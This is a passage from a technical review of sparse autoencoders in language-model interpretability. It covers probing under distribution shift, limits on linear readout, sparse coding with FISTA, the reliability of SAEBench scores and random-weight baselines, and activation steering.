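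In Llama 3.1 8B, Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along a straight line made the predicted answer jump between values that aren't neighbours, while steering along a curve moved it through them in order. For weekdays, a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the model's usual ones was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. But they steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring of weekdays at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. A smooth change in output from steering at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents intermediate values.

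### How much the geometry explains

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts explain why steering with single sparse autoencoder latents is brittle, why latents are hard to describe automatically, and why different training runs learn different latents, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve.

Across training runs, they found that individual latents from different autoencoders matched poorly, while the groups arranged the values of a concept in much the same way. However, any two autoencoders that reconstruct the same activations well should preserve that arrangement, whatever makes their latents differ. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found also mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation, not to obviously continuous concepts. Absorption and hedging also occur when every feature has a single direction, so curvature isn't needed to explain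 them.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested this more directly with an autoencoder that switches groups of six directions on or off together, so one group can represent a plane or a larger space. They compared it with three ordinary designs on GPT-2, each with 24,576 directions. The concept families included weekdays, months, colours and countries. A "member" is one item in a family, such as a particular weekday or country.

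| Measure | Groups of six | Best ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Language model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised average absorption from 23.9% to 43.4% for concept families, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% for first letters. This suggests that extra dimensions matter mainly for concepts with many related values. The scoring method may explain part of the family result, because it treats a whole group as one unit but scores each ordinary latent separately.

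The groups were harder to describe automatically than single latents, which counts against the idea that descriptions fail mainly because they cover only part of a manifold. Adding a group's steering vector in Mistral 7B raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. Dalili and Mahdavi compared this effect with those of other groups and random vectors but not single latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether geometry makes single-latent steering brittle.

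## Detecting a concept when the data change

People usually fit a detector on one collection of texts and use it on another, which may come from a different domain or language, or combine concepts in new ways. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, for example, did much worse on role-play conversations than on held-out facts. Sparse autoencoders might help because they learn their latents from a large body of general text, so a classifier built on a few latents should be less likely to pick up accidental features of a small labelled set.

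### Sparse codes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes were k-sparse, using the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They also applied five ordinary methods directly to the activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

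Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score makes them look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, and only then measured its test score. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding an option can lower the score because it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

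Ordinary methods are hard to beat when data are plentiful and clean, so the study also made the tasks harder.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | as few as 2 training examples | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain over logistic regression |
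| Covariate shift | test texts in another language or style | often worse than logistic regression |

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the definition of the concept stays the same. Eight of the tasks had a test set with this shift. In one, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the texts were translated into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not show that it misses the French phrase.

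The probes could also have failed because they included irrelevant latents. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the lowest. This raised the AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, much less than the shift had lowered it. The probes therefore failed mainly because the relevant latents did not generalise.

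Latents did make it easier to spot cues that would fail on new data. One latent that responds mainly to punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a detector that relied on this difference would fail once someone trimmed the texts. The researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

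SAE probes had a slight advantage in an earlier test on a single dataset. The test used the maximum of each latent over all tokens and compared it with the maximum of each activation coordinate, a weak baseline because single coordinates have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes pooled this way beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. The pooled probes' share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline probe that pools the raw activations by attention. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which early gains for autoencoders vanished once the researchers found a strong baseline.

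Engels, who co-led the study, later took the results as a sign that autoencoders do not fully capture the concepts a model uses. But the paper raises the possibility that even the model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues also used layer 20 because the ordinary methods worked best there, which may have favoured those methods in the comparison.

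### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar comparison in March 2025, testing how well probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes on raw activations were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe on one latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones they did clearly worse than the probes on raw activations.

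Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of this gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the raw activations. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information, which a better way of choosing latents would not recover.

The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, although it later released Gemma Scope 2. The result doesn't conflict with Peng and colleagues' case for using autoencoders to find unknown concepts, because the concept in this test was known and labelled.

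### Encoded linearly but not readable linearly

Barin-Pacela and colleagues agree that autoencoders do badly on new data, but don't conclude that sparse codes are the wrong approach. Their argument starts from the distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define precisely in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Wz, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with x gives that feature's strength, up to a small error.

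Suppose that law has the direction (1, 0) and formality has the direction (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, but the probe vector (1, −0.75) still measures law exactly, because its dot product with the law direction is 1 and its dot product with the formality direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The vector (0, 1.25) measures formality exactly in the same way. A probe vector therefore has to be perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but it doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature it measures.

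With a third feature in the direction (0, 1), no linear probe can read law exactly, although the activation is still a weighted sum of the feature directions. The probe would have to give zero on both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), but in a plane only the zero vector does that, and it gives zero on law too. If the features are so sparse that only one is ever present at a time, a person could still read all three with a nonlinear rule, by checking which of the three directions the activation lies along.

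Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the list is z and the measurements are the coordinates of x. Recovery requires directions that keep different sparse lists distinguishable, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* includes this condition in its version of the linear representation hypothesis.

### How many dimensions a readout needs

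Let m be the number of concepts and k the largest number active at once. Nonlinear recovery is possible with a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout with a small error for every possible combination needs a number at least proportional to (k² / ln k) ln(m/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two for a million concepts with 100 active:

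| Readout | Formula with the constant set to 1 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 100 × ln(10,000) | about 920 |
| Linear | (10,000 / ln 100) × ln(10,000) | about 20,000 |

A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for a linear readout. However, both estimates of the dimensions required set unknown constants to one. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which raises that estimate to roughly 1,840 dimensions. The constant for the linear readout depends on the error allowed. The proof also requires k to be small compared with m, and at a million concepts it covers only k below about 58. The figure of 20,000 therefore illustrates how the requirement grows, but it is not a proven minimum for this example.

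The factor k² arises because the readout must work for every combination of active concepts. With 100 active concepts, a simple way to guarantee an error below 0.5 is to keep every overlap below 0.5 / 100 = 0.005, which is small enough even if all the overlaps add up with the same sign. If the signs vary at random, the overlaps partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of k, so overlaps of about 0.05 give a typical error of 0.5. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many dimensions.

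Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out this milder case. For one fixed set of active concepts with random directions and no noise, a linear readout of every concept has an error below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ)

The number of dimensions needed now grows with k instead of k². For a million concepts with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. That many are enough, but fewer may also work.

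A linear probe can work well for one chosen concept even where a linear readout of all concepts would fail. With random directions, 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts of strength 1, the interference on any one probe has a standard deviation of about √(100 / 4,096) = 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so a probe for an absent concept gives a false alarm about 0.07% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes. But a million such probes would produce about 690 false alarms per token, compared with 100 concepts actually present. This estimate assumes random overlaps, and probes can do worse when concepts that occur together also have overlapping directions.

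Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU to each probe hardly changes the requirement. Vompa points out that a standard autoencoder's encoder has this form, so it has much the same limit as a linear readout.

### Solving for each activation separately

The alternative to a one-step encoder is to search for the best sparse list separately for each activation. With the directions W fixed, the search minimises

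½‖x − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

by repeating the step

z ← shrink(z + ηWᵀ(x − Wz))

The difference x − Wz is the part of the activation that the current strengths do not reconstruct. Multiplying by Wᵀ projects that part onto each direction, and η sets the size of the step. The shrink function moves every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 4), with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. Starting from zero, the first step gives the strengths 1.4, 1.9 and 2.4. These reconstruct (2.84, 3.82), which is close to the activation, but the third direction alone could get as close with a lower total strength. Later steps therefore lower the first two strengths and raise the third. After about 120 steps, only the third is left, at 4.8.

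FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adds momentum to these steps so that the search converges faster, but it still typically needs 100 to 300 steps. A sparse autoencoder computes its latents in one step, using encoder weights that work well on average for the training data. This is called amortised inference, because the work of training is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the latents that the encoder computes and those that a separate search would find. It can grow when new combinations of concepts appear, because the encoder was trained on the old ones.

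### Concepts in new combinations

To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from known concepts and held out some combinations from training. The smallest version has three concepts, say law, finance and sport, with two active at a time. The training data combine law with finance and finance with sport, while the test data combine law with sport. A classifier has to tell whether the strength of law is above 0.5. Because law never appears without finance in training, the classifier can do well there partly by detecting finance, but this shortcut fails on the test data.

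The larger versions work the same way. In training, the target concept appears only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the test it appears only with those from the other half. Training examples without the target can contain any combination of concepts.

Two of the methods used FISTA. One was given the true directions, which are unknown for a real model, so its result was the best that could be expected. The other learned the directions by alternating between finding the strengths for fixed directions and adjusting the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. A logistic regression on each method's output then predicted the label.

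With the true directions, FISTA was right on about 97% of the new combinations for lists of 50 to 10,000 concepts. The concepts were therefore recoverable, and the other methods' failures were avoidable. In these simulations, true features also helped a classifier a great deal, which bears on the doubt about whether they would.

The other methods' results depended on the size of the problem. With 100 concepts, 10 active and 47 dimensions, FISTA with learned directions reached 88% on new combinations, compared with 68% for a linear probe and less for the sparse autoencoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured how well each method recovered the concepts, by matching each concept with one learned unit and averaging the correlations. On familiar combinations, FISTA with learned directions reached about 0.98 after 1,000 training examples. TopK and ReLU autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and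 0.45 with up to 100,000 examples, and a JumpReLU autoencoder fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Encoder or dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its encoder activates the wrong latents or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained autoencoder's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this change should have fixed most of the failure.

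Changing the encoder made little difference in most cases. The correlation with the true concepts was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when FISTA was also used to learn the directions. Starting the FISTA search from the autoencoder's encoding made no difference after 100 steps. The dictionary was therefore the limiting factor, because no search can find the right concepts if their directions are missing.

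TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 concepts, about 90% of its directions were close to true ones, but only about half of the latents it activated were correct. Its directions alone were enough for a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations, so the encoder was a large part of the problem here. Starting from these directions, the alternating method reached 0.94 in five rounds, compared with about 50 rounds from random directions.

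With 5,000 concepts, neither approach learned the right directions. The average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions was about 0.2 to 0.35, and about 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct. FISTA with learned directions lost its advantage over the linear probe. The experiments show that sparse coding works when the directions are right, but they don't provide a way to learn those directions for the very large number of concepts that a language model probably uses.

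Vompa's experiments on real activations also suggest that the gains from a better encoder vary. His method refines an autoencoder's first answer over several steps. In an image model, eight steps raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the activation with a standard TopK autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The rise was 0.098 with four refinement steps and 0.132 with sixteen. Another encoder, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, reduced the rise to 0.041. Vompa attributes this improvement to the few very strong latents in language models, which this encoder can subtract before picking weaker ones. He did not test whether any of these encoders detect concepts better on new data.

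### Results on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on two language models, using eight text classification datasets from SAEBench. These cover professions in biographies, product reviews, news topics, programming languages and the languages of the European Parliament. The table gives the average accuracy of a logistic regression on each method's output.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
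|---|---|---|
| FISTA with learned directions | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder (TopK for Gemma) | 92.21% | 94.63% |

On Gemma, FISTA did better than the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets and better than the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points in both models. The Pythia test used 1,000 test texts per dataset, so this lead amounts to fewer than two texts in each. The Pythia methods also learned their directions from only 50,000 tokens, a hundredth of what Delisle and Tan used for their small autoencoders. FISTA's lead over the TopK autoencoder on Gemma was larger, at 1.16 points, but it is unclear how reliable sparse probing scores are.

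All of these tests were in distribution, with test texts from the same datasets as the training texts. No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so failure on new combinations and the success of FISTA with the true directions have been shown only on synthetic data. The Gemma results show that solving for each activation separately is practical with 16,384 directions, but not that it makes a detector more robust.

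Someone with labels for two concepts can run a small test of this kind on a real model. For example, they could train a detector for law on formal legal texts and on formal and informal texts about other subjects, leaving out informal legal texts. They would then check whether it separates legal texts from others as well among informal texts as among held-out formal ones. If it doesn't, adding informal legal texts to the training data is a more promising first step than switching to sparse codes, since broader training data was enough for the linear lie detector of von Klinski and colleagues.

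## Measuring the quality of a sparse dictionary

With synthetic data, researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the features they built into the data. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers use indirect scores to judge dictionaries trained on its activations. *SAEBench* collects the most widely used scores. Some are too noisy to distinguish similar autoencoders, and on others an autoencoder with partly random weights does almost as well as a fully trained one.

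### What the scores compute

The reconstruction score uses three values of the language model's prediction loss: the usual loss, the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activation, and the loss with the activation set to zero.

loss recovered = (loss with zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zero − usual loss)

If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with the activation set to zero, the score is (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 0.95. The score is high even though the reconstruction raises the loss by a fifth, because setting the activation to zero raises it far more.

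Sparse probing measures how accurately a probe limited to k latents detects a labelled concept in new texts. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks on which Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoders with ordinary probes. It also tunes the strength of the probe's penalty for each task.

For the automatic label score, a language model uses a latent's label to predict which of 14 passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. Ten of the 14 passages for each latent are random, so a model that always predicted "no" would score about 0.71.

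Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether the autoencoder has separate latents for two concepts that occur together. In one of its training sets, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a probe for profession also learns to detect gender. The test sets the N latents most closely tied to gender to zero, then measures the probe's accuracy on texts with all four combinations:

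SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is 10 / 35 = 0.29.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It sets the N latents that matter most to one probe to zero and compares the damage:

TPP = drop in that probe's accuracy − average drop in the other probes' accuracy

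If removing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 4 points on average, the score is 0.16.

The RAVEL score averages Cause and Iso after latents are swapped, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. For comparison, *SAEBench* includes a supervised search for directions, which scored 0.87.

The benchmark's two remaining scores measure absorption and how well suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge. In tests of more than 200 autoencoders, larger dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and label scores, but in most designs they had worse absorption and SCR scores. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight scores, despite slightly worse reconstruction. No single L0 was best on every score, but values from 50 to 150 were a reasonable compromise. *SAEBench* advises against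 combining the scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

### How much the scores vary

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, two of the five scores that favoured Matryoshka autoencoders. In his May 2026 audit, he first scored one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any difference between the runs was noise in the score.

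| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest difference worth trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
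| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the 95% level when two autoencoders are each scored once. It is about 3.93 times the standard deviation. For TPP it is almost as large as the score itself, so one autoencoder would need to score nearly twice as high as the other for the difference to be significant.

By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per autoencoder lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5. The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula. With five runs per autoencoder, a TPP difference of about 0.03 would be large enough to trust.

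These thresholds leave out a second source of variation, which is that training the same design again produces a different autoencoder. Chanin therefore trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL and sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5. For SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different variant scored best in each of the three starts. This would happen by chance 38% of the time for any one score, so these two results only illustrate the problem.

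Scores should also improve as an autoencoder trains. Chanin followed four autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens. The sae-probes, sparse probing, label and RAVEL scores all rose, but TPP fell in all four when N was 50 or more. SCR at N = 10 fell in both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A falling score isn't necessarily wrong, since longer training might spread a concept over more latents. We need data with known features to tell whether it is wrong.

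### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of artificial activations for this purpose. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a weighted sum of about 34 of 16,384 features. Some features are common, but most are rare. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Features are also weakly correlated. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

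Two measures compare a dictionary with the true features. The first pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity between their directions. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Ordinary probes can therefore beat autoencoders even when every concept is a linear direction. Part of the gap probably comes from the small dictionary, which makes hedging more likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this because they want designs that work at a realistic size.

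Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved but recovery got worse. Vompa found that an encoder of this kind did the least damage to Qwen3-4B's predictions, but given these results, that is weak evidence that it finds better latents.

Chanin used the same artificial data to test the scores themselves. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs and checked whether those with more accurate directions also scored higher. Artificial data has no words, so he could not test label scores or RAVEL this way.

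| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy of directions |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 to 16 | 0.48 to 0.87, depending on k and the task |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 |

A perfect dictionary built from the true features had a lower SCR score at N = 10 than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, even though SCR looks acceptable at that N. In a variant of the data where features were active more often, the correlation at N = 10 was −0.10, although that test used only five trained autoencoders. Sparse probing has the milder problem that its score could not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones on single-feature tasks at k = 16, because almost every autoencoder was over 99% accurate.

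The sae-probes score was the most reliable in the audit, but it doesn't test an autoencoder's decoder. Chanin took a public autoencoder and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its activation values but received another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the label score at 0.790, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing and label scores use only the activation values, so they don't measure whether a latent's direction is right for steering or editing.

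### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the recovery problem harder by putting 3,200 random feature directions into only 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They also made it easier by keeping the features independent and giving each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

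| | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies, TopK | not stated | 99.9% |
| Equal frequencies, three other designs | about 67% | almost none |
| Variable frequencies, TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Variable frequencies, three other designs | about 71% | 7–9% |

The other designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. When all features occurred equally often, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. When their frequencies varied, almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Explained variance alone would have given no reason to prefer TopK in that setting.

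This test is extreme because it has only 100 dimensions. By the estimate from compressed sensing, identifying which 20 of 3,200 features are active takes about 20 × ln(160) = 101 dimensions if the constant is 1, and about 200 if it is 2, the value Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations. The same calculation for *SynthSAEBench* gives about 420 dimensions, well below the 768 it has. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions could be learned when all features were equally common.

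The ranking of designs also depends on the set-up, so synthetic tests are better for exposing failures than for choosing the best design. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had earlier found Matryoshka best among the designs they tested, but they did not test TopK, and the two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery.

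### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder can score if training is not allowed to learn part of it. They trained three kinds of baseline alongside ordinary autoencoders:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
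- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. In the paper's summary, the baselines score nearly as high as the trained autoencoders on the label test (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The label test here used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.5.

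No single baseline achieved all of these results. The frozen decoder produced the probing score of 0.69, but its RAVEL score was 0.55, little better than the score for an edit that changes nothing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the RAVEL score of 0.73 but scored 0.66 on probing. The frozen encoder scored 0.64 on both, and only about 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7.

The gaps between the trained autoencoders and the baselines are also more consistent than the summary suggests. Two designs, three model layers and five versions of the baselines gave 30 comparisons for each score. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for RAVEL. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a gap that was not significant could still be real. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51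 to 0.53 on RAVEL, so a near tie there is weak evidence that the baselines are as good.

Chanin's shuffled decoder helps explain the close scores. Label scores and sparse probing depend only on the encoder, which is free to learn in both the frozen and soft-frozen decoder baselines. Good results from these baselines therefore show that the scores don't test the decoder's directions, but they don't show that an autoencoder learns nothing from training.

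### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. Suppose it starts in direction r, at right angles to a true feature f. It can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latent could learn a great deal about the feature while staying within the limit.

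Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the 0.8 limit of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match between a latent and a feature, but a latent could still partially match one, so their tests with stricter limits are more informative. The table also includes the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. The second column gives the highest cosine that a latent can reach with a feature if it starts at right angles to that feature.

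| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with the feature | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Movement of the decoder directions doesn't explain the probing results, because the fully frozen decoder did as well as the soft-frozen ones. On RAVEL, the score stays high when the directions can turn a little but drops when they can't turn at all, so the small turns probably carry useful information. But a dictionary whose directions are still mostly random can match a trained one on RAVEL, so a high score is poor evidence that single latents point along the model's features. The stricter tests did not include label scores.

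### Autoencoders on untrained models

Another control is to train the autoencoder as usual but randomise the language model's weights. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable latents even in a transformer with random weights. *SAEBench* followed up by training autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's trained weights and once with its random initial weights.

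Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model than for the random one, and both were far above the scores for single coordinates of the activation. The trained model scored clearly higher on sparse probing and SCR, but the random model scored higher on TPP. *SAEBench* cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result because the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

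Even with random weights, a model's activations depend on the words it receives. Ordinary probes were 84% accurate on the random Pythia and 94% accurate on the trained one. A latent that responds to one common word can therefore get a clear label even though the model has learned nothing. A good label score is evidence that the latent responds to something a person can describe, but this may come straight from the input text.

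### A checking procedure

Someone who claims that a new autoencoder is better, or that its latents are meaningful, can check the claim in five steps:

1. Shuffle the decoder and score the autoencoder again. If the score stays the same, use another one, such as RAVEL, for any claim about directions.
2. Train each design from at least three random starts and score each result with several seeds. Repeat this at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. Trust a difference only if it exceeds both the scoring noise and the spread between training runs.
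3. Train the three random baselines on the same data with the same settings, and compare them with the new autoencoder one score at a time. For claims based on labels, also train an autoencoder on a randomly initialised copy of the language model.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the whole raw activation for the same tasks. A probe on one or a few coordinates is too weak a comparison.
5. Train the same design on synthetic data and measure how well it recovers the features, ignoring explained variance. On *SynthSAEBench*, this takes 15–20 minutes per autoencoder on one high-end GPU.

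Retraining autoencoders on a language model takes the most time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each autoencoder, so three random starts and three baselines would take about three days at a single L0. Someone who only wants to use a public autoencoder can shuffle its decoder and fit the raw-activation probe without training another autoencoder. The synthetic test is less useful to them because it evaluates a design and its training settings, not the particular dictionary they downloaded.

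## Changing one concept without changing others

Label scores and sparse probing test whether a latent is active on the right texts. Researchers have to steer with the latent to find out whether it also controls the model's output. Ideally, steering changes the target concept, keeps the text fluent and leaves other concepts unchanged, but many comparisons of steering methods don't measure the effect on other concepts.

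### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of a direction d to the activation at one layer, usually on every token:

x′ = x + αd

The number α is the strength. The direction can come from a difference in means, a probe or the decoder of a sparse autoencoder.

With an autoencoder, it is also possible to clamp a latent, which means setting it to a fixed value α. Passing the activation through the autoencoder loses some information, and this loss would change the output even if the latent stayed the same. *Steering LLMs?* describes a procedure that avoids this:

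1. Compute the latents and the reconstruction x̂, and save the error e = x − x̂.
2. Set the chosen latent to α and leave the others unchanged.
3. Decode the result and add e back.

The decoder only adds up directions, so everything except the chosen latent cancels out. If the latent's value was z before the change, the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − z)d

Clamping is therefore the same as adding the latent's direction, except that the amount varies from token to token. In the earlier autoencoder example, a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) had a value of 5 on the activation (3.4, 3.7). Clamping it to 10 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (6.4, 7.7). On a token where the latent is inactive, clamping it to 10 adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8).

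### Choosing the strength

If the steering strength is too low, the text doesn't visibly change, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows this with a latent for "hair" and the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman dressed in black, as it did without steering. At medium strength, it wrote about a girl with messy hair. At high strength, it repeated the word "hair".

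Steering strongly toward one concept can weaken information about others, partly because most current models rescale activations before each attention module and MLP. Suppose an activation has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The sum has length about 51, and rescaling it to length 10 shrinks the original activation to about a fifth of its usual size. Later layers then receive mostly the steering direction and little information about the rest of the sentence.

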